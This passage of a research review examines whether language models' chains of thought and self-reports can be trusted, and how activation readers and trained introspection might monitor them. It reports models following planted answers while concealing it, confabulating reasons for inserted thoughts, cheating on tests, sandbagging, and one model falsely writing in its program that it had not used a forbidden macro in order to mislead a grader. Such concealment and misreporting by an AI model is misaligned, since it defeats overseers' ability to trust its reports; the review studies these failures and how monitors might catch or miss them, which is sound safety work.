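One hint encoded the answer C as the remainder of 26 divided by 4, which is 2. Most models followed such hints without showing their working barely more often than they would have chosen the hinted wrong answer by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the hints fairly often, but it almost always showed its working. Qwen3.5-122B was the clearest exception. It followed hints without showing its working at a rate 17 percentage points above chance, though it received a different type of hint.

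In a 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, OpenAI researcher Korbak argues that transformers have to put their reasoning into words on difficult tasks, and that models struggle to keep information out of their chain of thought even when instructed to.

Difficulty depends on the model. When the hint required multiplying large numbers, writing out the reasoning improved GPT-5.5's decoding accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. Opus could do most of these multiplications without writing them out. Still, models usually wrote out their decoding even when they didn't need to. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that this is a habit from training, and warn that it could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

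Models also have less need to write out their reasoning than they once did. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that models are becoming much smarter without any verbalised reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this improvement to better pretraining and some changes in architecture. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers have observed something similar in the company's Astra model.

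All this makes a chain of thought much better at exposing plans than impulses. A coding agent that needs twenty steps to disguise an edit to its tests will probably have to write some of those steps down. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor reading an agent's reasoning caught 95% of one kind of cheating on tests, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. But a slight inclination to give a worried boyfriend manipulative advice doesn't require a long calculation, so the model doesn't have to write it down. The proposal by Laukkonen and colleagues relies on catching such inclinations early.

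### What happens when a model writes "wait"

The most famous pause in a chain of thought belongs to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that Laukkonen and colleagues cite as an early sign of mindfulness. DeepSeek trained it by rewarding correct answers and a standard format, without giving it examples of good reasoning. In the published excerpt, the model is solving

$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$$

It squares both sides, rearranges and squares again, which gives

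$$x^4-2ax^2-x+a^2-a=0$$

Then it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

If the pause came from an internal conflict signal, as Laukkonen and colleagues suppose, it is hard to see what the conflict was about. The algebra up to that point is correct, and one can finish the problem by treating the last equation as a quadratic in *a*. After the pause, the model goes back to the original equation and squares both sides again. The excerpt stops before any new idea appears.

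Such remarks may not have come from the reward training at all. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found them in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek turned into R1-Zero. The base model had learned to predict text, and people often write "wait" when working through mathematics problems. The paper also found that R1-Zero wasn't reliably more accurate when it reflected on its work, but a model may reflect more on harder problems, which could hide a benefit from reflection.

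*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) followed models through training and examined more than a million chains of thought. Changes of approach partway through were rare, didn't become more common with training and seldom improved accuracy. But accuracy improved when the researchers made a model reconsider at points where its predictions were uncertain. This uncertainty could have been used to decide when to reconsider, but the models apparently made poor use of it when they reconsidered on their own.

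A pause can improve a model's answers even when nothing in the model signaled a need for one. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, had software add the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop reasoning. The model's score on a 30-problem mathematics contest rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems. Still, the word came from the software, so it can't have been a report of anything in the model.

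#### Prompts that structure self-monitoring

In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) tried something closer to a mindfulness instruction. Their prompts, based on the psychologist Ann Brown's account of how people regulate their thinking, made two small models plan, monitor and evaluate their work. People then read the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-8B, and recorded what happened when it made a mistake.

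With ordinary prompts, the model explicitly acknowledged a possible problem in 51.2% of its flawed answers, identified the problem in 27.9%, and improved the answer in 16.3%. With the structured prompts, it identified the problem in 58.3% of its flawed answers and improved 50.0% of them. Judging by the error rates that Elenjical and colleagues report, these percentages come from about 43 and 24 mistakes, so the number of improved answers rose from roughly 7 to 12.

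This is some of the better evidence that writing about its own reasoning can help a model correct it. It also distinguishes noticing mistakes from fixing them, since the model with ordinary prompts voiced doubts about half of its mistakes but did little with those doubts. However, the figures cover only flawed answers, so they don't show how often the model voiced the same doubts when its reasoning was sound.

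Constant monitoring under the structured prompts also lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, which isn't a reasoning model, from 80.7% to 69.6% on school mathematics problems. On a test of finding and correcting errors, its accuracy rose from 52.9% to 68.1%, but ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised it to 75.0%. Qwen, which already wrote out its reasoning, did no worse on the school problems and gained a few points on the error test.

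#### Noticing and giving in

Dhoot and colleagues found an odd kind of self-monitoring when they tested versions of OLMo-3 from different stages of training. After the stage that trained it to imitate good answers, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that a planted answer was different, and accepted the planted answer anyway. In one case it wrote, "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why."

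After the next training stage, direct preference optimization, the model followed the hint in 15% of its answers, down from 19%. When it did follow the hint, it concealed this more often (57%, up from 43%) and tended to argue for the planted answer as if it had reached that answer independently. Macar and colleagues found that the same kind of training enabled a later version of OLMo to detect injected concepts. The two results may be unrelated, but getting better at one test of self-monitoring doesn't make a model's account of itself more open.

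### Experiments that alter the text

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought affects a model's answer by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut the text short or inserted mistakes into it. The answers changed often on some tasks but hardly at all on others, where the model must have been able to reach its answer without the reasoning it had written.

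Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists that almost always included Einstein, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning as if the model had written it. An extreme version said to avoid Einstein out of hatred for humans, and a plausible version said that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. If the model left Einstein out, the researchers asked it why.

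| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected item included, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Included after the extreme thought | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Included after the plausible thought | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Admitted the extreme thought when asked | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Admitted the plausible thought when asked | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted thoughts had a very large effect on the answers. The models rarely admitted the extreme ones, and gave reasons like wanting a more diverse list or not wanting Einstein to overshadow the others. Hao and colleagues also found that activation patterns associated with sycophancy and deception were strong while the models made up these reasons. This might mean the models were hiding something rather than innocently confabulating, although an embarrassing subject could also activate such patterns.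 Qwen3-235B was willing to admit the plausible thought but not the hateful one, which also suggests that it was hiding something.

The models also treated the inserted thought as their own. When the researchers put the same instruction in the user's message, the model attributed it to the user, but when they put it in the reasoning, the model wrote as if it had made the decision itself. Claude Opus 4.1 usually disowned the word "bread" when Lindsey inserted it into its response, but that was a single word unrelated to the conversation. A sentence in the right place and the right style seems to be much harder to disown. This is a problem for a mindful system that monitors itself by reading its reasoning, because a foreign thought may look like any other.

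Another experiment suggests that the text can help even when it is unrelated to the problem. Stechly, Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes, using the written steps of a search algorithm as the reasoning. They then trained other models on steps unrelated to the maze being solved. These models performed about as well, and did better on some unfamiliar mazes.

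The content of the text can matter. Einstein disappeared from the lists because the inserted sentence said to avoid him, whereas the maze models had never learned human language and so had no prior reason to treat their steps as meaningful. In both experiments, the text changed what the models did, whether or not it described how they were doing it.

### Four views of the text

Kambhampati and colleagues take the most sceptical position in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025). They accept that writing intermediate text makes models more accurate, but they deny that the text is a record of thinking, and they treat a word like "aha" as just another generated token. R1-Zero's pause and the invented cosine fit this view well. The decoded hints fit it less well. When a model writes that X is 23 and D is 3, adds them and divides by 4, and can't get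 the answer any other way, the text describes steps the model is using. Kambhampati and colleagues are right that nobody should accept a trace as accurate without other evidence, but some traces are more trustworthy than others.

Others hold that the text can be functional monitoring, because whatever the model writes becomes input and changes what follows. Korbak's argument supports part of this view, as does the reply by Laukkonen and colleagues that functional analogues of contemplative insight may be enough. Some evidence comes from OLMo-3, which at most stages of training resisted the planted answer better when it could write out its reasoning. In the final version, the planted answer's effect was 19 percentage points without a chain of thought and 7 with one. The exception was the preference-training stage, where the effect was 9 points without a chain of thought and 11 with one.

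But a chain of thought can improve an answer without any monitoring. A student who has to write out every step will make fewer mistakes, even if they never ask whether a step is wrong. To count as monitoring, even in a functional sense, a model's remarks and corrections should come more often when something has gone wrong. The recoveries reported by Elenjical and colleagues are some evidence that they do, but the million chains of thought are evidence against it.

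Lindsey's internality criterion is stricter still, because it excludes anything a model works out by reading its own words. Most self-correction in a chain of thought could fail this test and still work well. But the criterion doesn't exclude all chains of thought, because a signal in the stored activations could cause the first "wait". Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B that made a reasoning model built from it go back and reconsider more often. The same direction had no such effect in the original Llama, so reasoning training seems to have connected an existing direction to backtracking.

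It is still unclear what the quantity tracks. If it rises when the reasoning is wrong, a "wait" that depends on it would be a crude but real report. If it only makes words like "wait" more likely, it resembles the vectors that made Bozoukov and colleagues' models describe themselves as risk-takers. Researchers could test this by adapting Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' method, keeping the written reasoning the same while changing only the stored activations, and seeing whether the model stops to reconsider.

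The comparison with human thought is more favorable to the models. People talk to themselves and think on paper. When a historian called the physicist Richard Feynman's notes a record of his work, Feynman objected that he had done the work on the paper. A chain of thought is more like those notes than like a report, and the notes were part of Feynman's thinking even though they didn't describe what his neurons were doing.

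The comparison with inner speech doesn't establish that a model is aware, though. On Carruthers's theory, even a person who hears "I'm drifting" in inner speech still has to interpret it, and the words could be wrong. Inner speech can also continue automatically. Some meditators silently label distractions with a word like "thinking", and they can keep repeating the label while planning dinner, so that it becomes part of the daydream. The label counts as meta-awareness only if the meditator used it because they noticed something, and it is in doubt whether a language model's words about itself are produced that way.

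### A remark that helps without being informative

A remark can be nearly worthless as a report and still improve a model's answers. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 chains of thought are flawed, and the model writes "I notice I am drifting" in 30% of the flawed ones and 28% of the sound ones. The sentence then appears in 600 flawed chains and 2,240 sound ones, so a reader who sees it should raise their estimate of the chance of a flaw only from 20% to 21.1%.

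Suppose the sentence always makes the model recheck its work, and rechecking fixes half of the flawed answers but spoils 3% of the sound ones.

| Which chains of thought the model rechecks | Number rechecked | Answers fixed | Answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the sentence | 2,840 | 300 | 67 | 233 |
| The same number, chosen at random | 2,840 | 284 | 68 | 216 |
| All of them | 10,000 | 1,000 | 240 | 760 |
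| Those with a better-targeted sentence (30% of flawed, 3% of sound) | 840 | 300 | 7 | 293 |

The sentence produces 233 more correct answers, but rechecking at random would have produced 216 of them. Almost all of the benefit therefore comes from rechecking, not from noticing when to recheck, and a developer would be wrong to credit the improvement to self-awareness. The added "Wait" in *s1* helped the model in much the same way.

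The difference becomes important if rechecking spoils more sound answers. If it spoiled 15% of them instead of 3%, the original sentence would fix 300 answers and spoil 336, a net loss of 36, while the better-targeted sentence would still produce a net gain of 264. Llama's lower score on school mathematics suggests that this is plausible, at least for small models.

Accuracy doesn't guarantee usefulness either. OLMo-3 correctly wrote that its calculation disagreed with the planted answer, then gave the planted answer. A remark can also be both accurate and useful without involving awareness in the meditator's sense, just as a written calculation can. To test whether a mindfulness instruction works, a developer would have to measure how often the model's remarks coincide with real errors and, separately, how much its answers improve, though neither measurement would show whether the model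 was aware of anything.

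## Training models, or separate readers, to report internal states

Even if language models lack access to their own states, engineers may be able to supply it. Classifiers often detect information in a model's activations that the model does not report, as in Ferrara's experiments with injected pain. Perhaps the model lacks only a link between its activations and its words. Researchers have tried to create one by training models to report on themselves, and by training a separate model to read the activations and describe them.

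### A gap that training can close

Language models can fail to report changes that a classifier can detect in their activations. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara altered the internal states of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. The main measure was the probability that a model's detection score is higher for an altered run than for an unaltered one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs. But in two of the models, a simple classifier reading the activations detected the alterations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy.

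Ferrara also gave the test to a model trained specifically to report alterations. It correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, even though the alterations used directions it hadn't been trained on. So the other models failed because they lacked something that training can provide.

One untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, came close to reporting the change. It gave the same answer every time but expressed less confidence in it after an alteration (0.647 on the same measure). Ferrara also tried to test whether models would mention an alteration without being asked, as mindfulness would require, but those runs produced no complete pairs to compare.

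### Training on injected concepts

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain trained three small Llama models on examples of their own altered activations. Each example had ten numbered sentences. The researchers injected a concept into one sentence, at a random layer, and trained the model to give that sentence's number. They then tested the models on 50 new concepts and on an untrained task, picking which of two sentences had the stronger injection.

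| Model | Finds the altered sentence (chance 10%) | Picks the stronger injection (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% before, 60.6% after | 30.2% before, 47.8% after |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% before, 34.7% after | 41.6% before, 42.5% after |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% before, 28.3% after | 44.1% before, 48.1% after |

The figures are averages over many layers and strengths. Hahami, Sinha and Jain conclude that the skill carried over to the new task, and a variant of the training raised the smallest model to 52.2%. But a model that ignored the injections would score 50%, because each pair appears both ways round. So on average, the training mostly stopped the smallest model from picking the wrong sentence more often than the right one. The best evidence of transfer is that this model reached 100% at its best combination of layer and strengths, up from 49.9%.

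Finding the altered sentence may not require much self-knowledge either. Rubin and colleagues showed that strong injections leave traces even in untrained networks. In one test, a classifier still located the altered sentence 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens of text, compared with 10.9% without an injection. Fine-tuning may teach a model to detect these traces, which an ordinary bias or subgoal might not leave. Hahami, Sinha and Jain say it is an open question whether the skill extends to natural cases such as anomalous reasoning.

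Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters to say whether a concept had been injected and to name it. They used 500 concepts and included runs with random noise or no injection so that the models would learn when to say no. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms on clean runs. Before training, it had detected 7.9%. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% after training.

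*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites this improvement as support for its finding that models by default show less introspective ability than they have. But the trained model had learned to detect vectors pointing in certain directions, not unusual states in general. Rivera and Africa also computed concept vectors by other methods and scaled them all to the same length. Gemma 2 9B detected 91% of the vectors from a method that produced nearly the same directions as the training vectors, but only 1% from a method that produced different directions.

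Their theoretical model suggests why direction is so important. It measures how easy an injection is to detect by a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR}=\alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

Here *v* is the injected vector, *α* is its strength, and Σ describes how the activations normally vary from prompt to prompt. In the simplest case, the ratio is the size of the shift divided by the normal spread in that direction. A shift of 4 units is easy to detect where activations usually vary by 1 unit (a ratio of 4), and hard to detect where they vary by 4 (a ratio of 1). This is discouraging for mindful monitoring, because a habit in a model's normal processing would presumably move its activations in directions where they already vary.

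#### Detection without correction

Laukkonen and colleagues want a system to correct itself when it notices a problem. Rivera and Africa tested whether models that can detect an injection are also better at resisting one. They asked 150 factual questions while pushing the models' activations towards a plausible wrong answer. All five models gave the wrong answer more often after detection training, with Gemma's rate rising from 14.1% to 39.6%.

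Part of the difference arises because untrained models often produced garbled text under strong injections, which doesn't count as a wrong answer. But the training also did damage even without injections. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of a set of harmful requests, up from 1%, and Gemma's score on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

Rivera and Africa think that detection and ordinary answering use different pathways. The trained model converts the injected vector into a signal that produces the words "I detect an injection", but doesn't use that signal to counteract the injection's effect on its answer. It is like a meditator who can always report daydreaming but never return to the breath. Rivera and Africa suggest also training models to answer correctly despite an injection, but don't know whether that would conflict with detecting it.

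### Training models to describe their habits

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report learned behaviours instead of momentary states. They made hundreds of variants, mostly of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as adding errors when a user asks for help with spelling. They then trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be added to any of the variants, to make each variant describe its own habit when asked. Further training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

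In a test with Qwen3-14B, the model correctly described 77.3% of new habits from the same broad categories with the adapter, and less than 10% without it. A harder test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden habits and not to disclose them. An AI investigator allowed ten guesses per model succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool.

The skill also carried over, though less completely, to models that differed more from the training examples. One such model had learned 52 ways to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers. With the adapter, it reported 16 of them, up from 2, but it never stated their shared aim of getting a high score. A mindful system would most need to detect aims of this kind.

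Shenoy and colleagues also tested habits the model already had before they trained the adapter on it. The adapter revealed these 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 22% to 26% when they added the same habits afterwards. An adapter may therefore be better at reporting what has changed in a model than what was already there.

False alarms are a serious problem. When a model has none of the habits from the training examples, the adapter tends to make it claim one of them anyway. With the adapter, two models that did sandbag (deliberately do badly on a test) claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, while similar models that didn't sandbag claimed it in 15.8%. If one model in ten sandbagged, a single claim at those rates would raise the probability of sandbagging from 10% to about 19%, which could justify a closer look but not much more.

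Much of the information seems to be available without the adapter. Adding a single constant vector to one layer of Qwen3-14B made correct reports 2.38 times as common. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that adapters draw out an ability the model already has, though they don't claim it is introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense. The model is also reporting lasting traits, like the preferences in Plunkett and colleagues' experiments, rather than monitoring its states as they occur.

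### Reading activations with another model

A separate reader avoids some of these problems, because developers can train it without changing the model they want to monitor. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a copy of a language model to answer questions about activations. The reader's prompt contains a question, such as whether a review is positive, and placeholder positions where they add the target model's activations to the reader's own. They train the reader on about a million examples of answering questions about the target's instructions, classifying text and predicting the words before or after the activations.

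One test used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The reader named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of interpreting activations. Karvonen and colleagues had never trained the reader on activations from models with secrets, so it had learned something fairly general. In another test, the reader identified the topic of a model's training, such as risky financial advice, from the difference between the model's activations before and after that training.

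A reader can also appear to succeed when it has found only what the text already shows. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that a reader may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. Singh and colleagues raised the same objection to the neurofeedback experiments. The secret-word test is less vulnerable to this objection because the word never appears in the text.

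### Natural language autoencoders

Karvonen and colleagues' reader needs training questions with known answers, and nobody knows the right answer to "What is the model thinking?" In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a method that doesn't need one. It works as a loop:

1. The target model processes some text, and the researchers record its activations at one token, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
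2. A copy of the model, the *verbalizer*, takes these activations as input and writes a description of them.
3. Another copy, the *reconstructor*, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original activations from it.
4. The gap between the original and rebuilt activations trains both copies. The reconstructor learns to make the gap smaller, and the verbalizer receives a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller gap.

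If *h* is the original list of activations, *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average over many texts, the quality of the reconstruction is

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

FVE stands for fraction of variance explained. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of the text, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. The loop then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

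The training loop doesn't reward descriptions for being true. The two copies could develop a private code in which ordinary words carried hidden information. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

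#### How they checked the descriptions

Some of the best evidence comes from editing a description of a model's activations and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and according to the description, it planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time.

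In another experiment, a prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Opus give odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the answer, so it probably changed something the model was using to decide.

Other checks used independent evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers later found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

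The descriptions also contain a lot of invented detail. One quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which weren't in the text. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

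Researchers can catch these errors by looking at the text, but they have no transcript of a model's thoughts against which to check a claim about its intentions. A description could be as plausible and as wrong as the explanations Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave. At best, researchers can check whether such claims become more common in situations where they are more likely to be true. For example, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often when the researchers made an evaluation more realistic.

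In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, although it never wrote this down. They showed such signs in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In a separate exercise, an AI auditor using the descriptions found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the model's training data, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

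#### From research to production

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December) that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. They aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason for the work is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalised reasoning.

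A monitor of this kind can give a useful warning without any awareness. But the continuous monitoring that Laukkonen and colleagues want is hard to achieve. The verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads, and Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. A classifier that needs less compute could check every step and trigger the verbalizer when it detected a possible problem, but any problem the classifier missed would go unreported.

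### Feeding a reader's output back to the model

During safety testing, the descriptions flagged a case much like that of the coding agent that edits its tests. Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a task, but it used one and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. According to the descriptions, it was thinking about how someone would grade the work and saw the line as a way to mislead them. None of this reasoning appeared in its written output.

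Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such descriptions to help people and AI auditors investigate a model. A developer could also show the descriptions to the model while it worked. Mythos might then have read that it appeared to be misleading a grader, and removed the macro.

Whether this would be self-monitoring depends partly on what counts as the self. If the self is only the language model, the model would be like the person reading a thermometer in Song and colleagues' thought experiment, since anyone else could read the description too. Its report would also fail Lindsey's internality criterion if the model got it by reading a description in the text. But the report would satisfy Comșa and Shanahan's looser definition, because the internal state would cause the description, which would cause the report.

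The answer changes if the system includes the reader. In Armstrong's theory, the brain's self-scanning process is also separate from the states it scans, but the introspection still belongs to the same person. A model with a permanent reader would have information about its states that its inputs and outputs don't reveal. A description such as "planning to mislead the grader" would also represent a state *as* a state. If the descriptions were accurate, the combined system could meet both of Singh and colleagues' conditions, even though the language model inside it had gained no new introspective ability. The reader would be roughly the monitoring module that Laukkonen and colleagues imagine, and it would supply the observations that they take for granted in their three-level model.

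Even if the monitoring were called the system's own, it would still depend on developers to train and check the reader. Laukkonen and colleagues' worry about overseeing far more capable models therefore applies to the reader too. Developers might be tempted to train the model until the warnings stopped, but this could teach it to continue the behaviour without triggering them. Rivera and Africa point to earlier work in which models learned to hide information from activation monitors.

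Wrongly telling a model that it plans to deceive might also do harm by influencing the model, as the inserted thoughts did in Hao and colleagues' experiments. Putting the description in a separate, clearly labelled message would probably be safer, because the model would be less likely to mistake it for its own decision.

A fair test of feedback would need to compare it with sham feedback. Researchers could give a model accurate descriptions of its current state in some runs and descriptions from unrelated runs in others, then count how many mistakes it corrected and how many correct answers it changed to wrong ones. If both kinds of description helped equally, the benefit would come from the interruption, as it probably did when software added the word "Wait".
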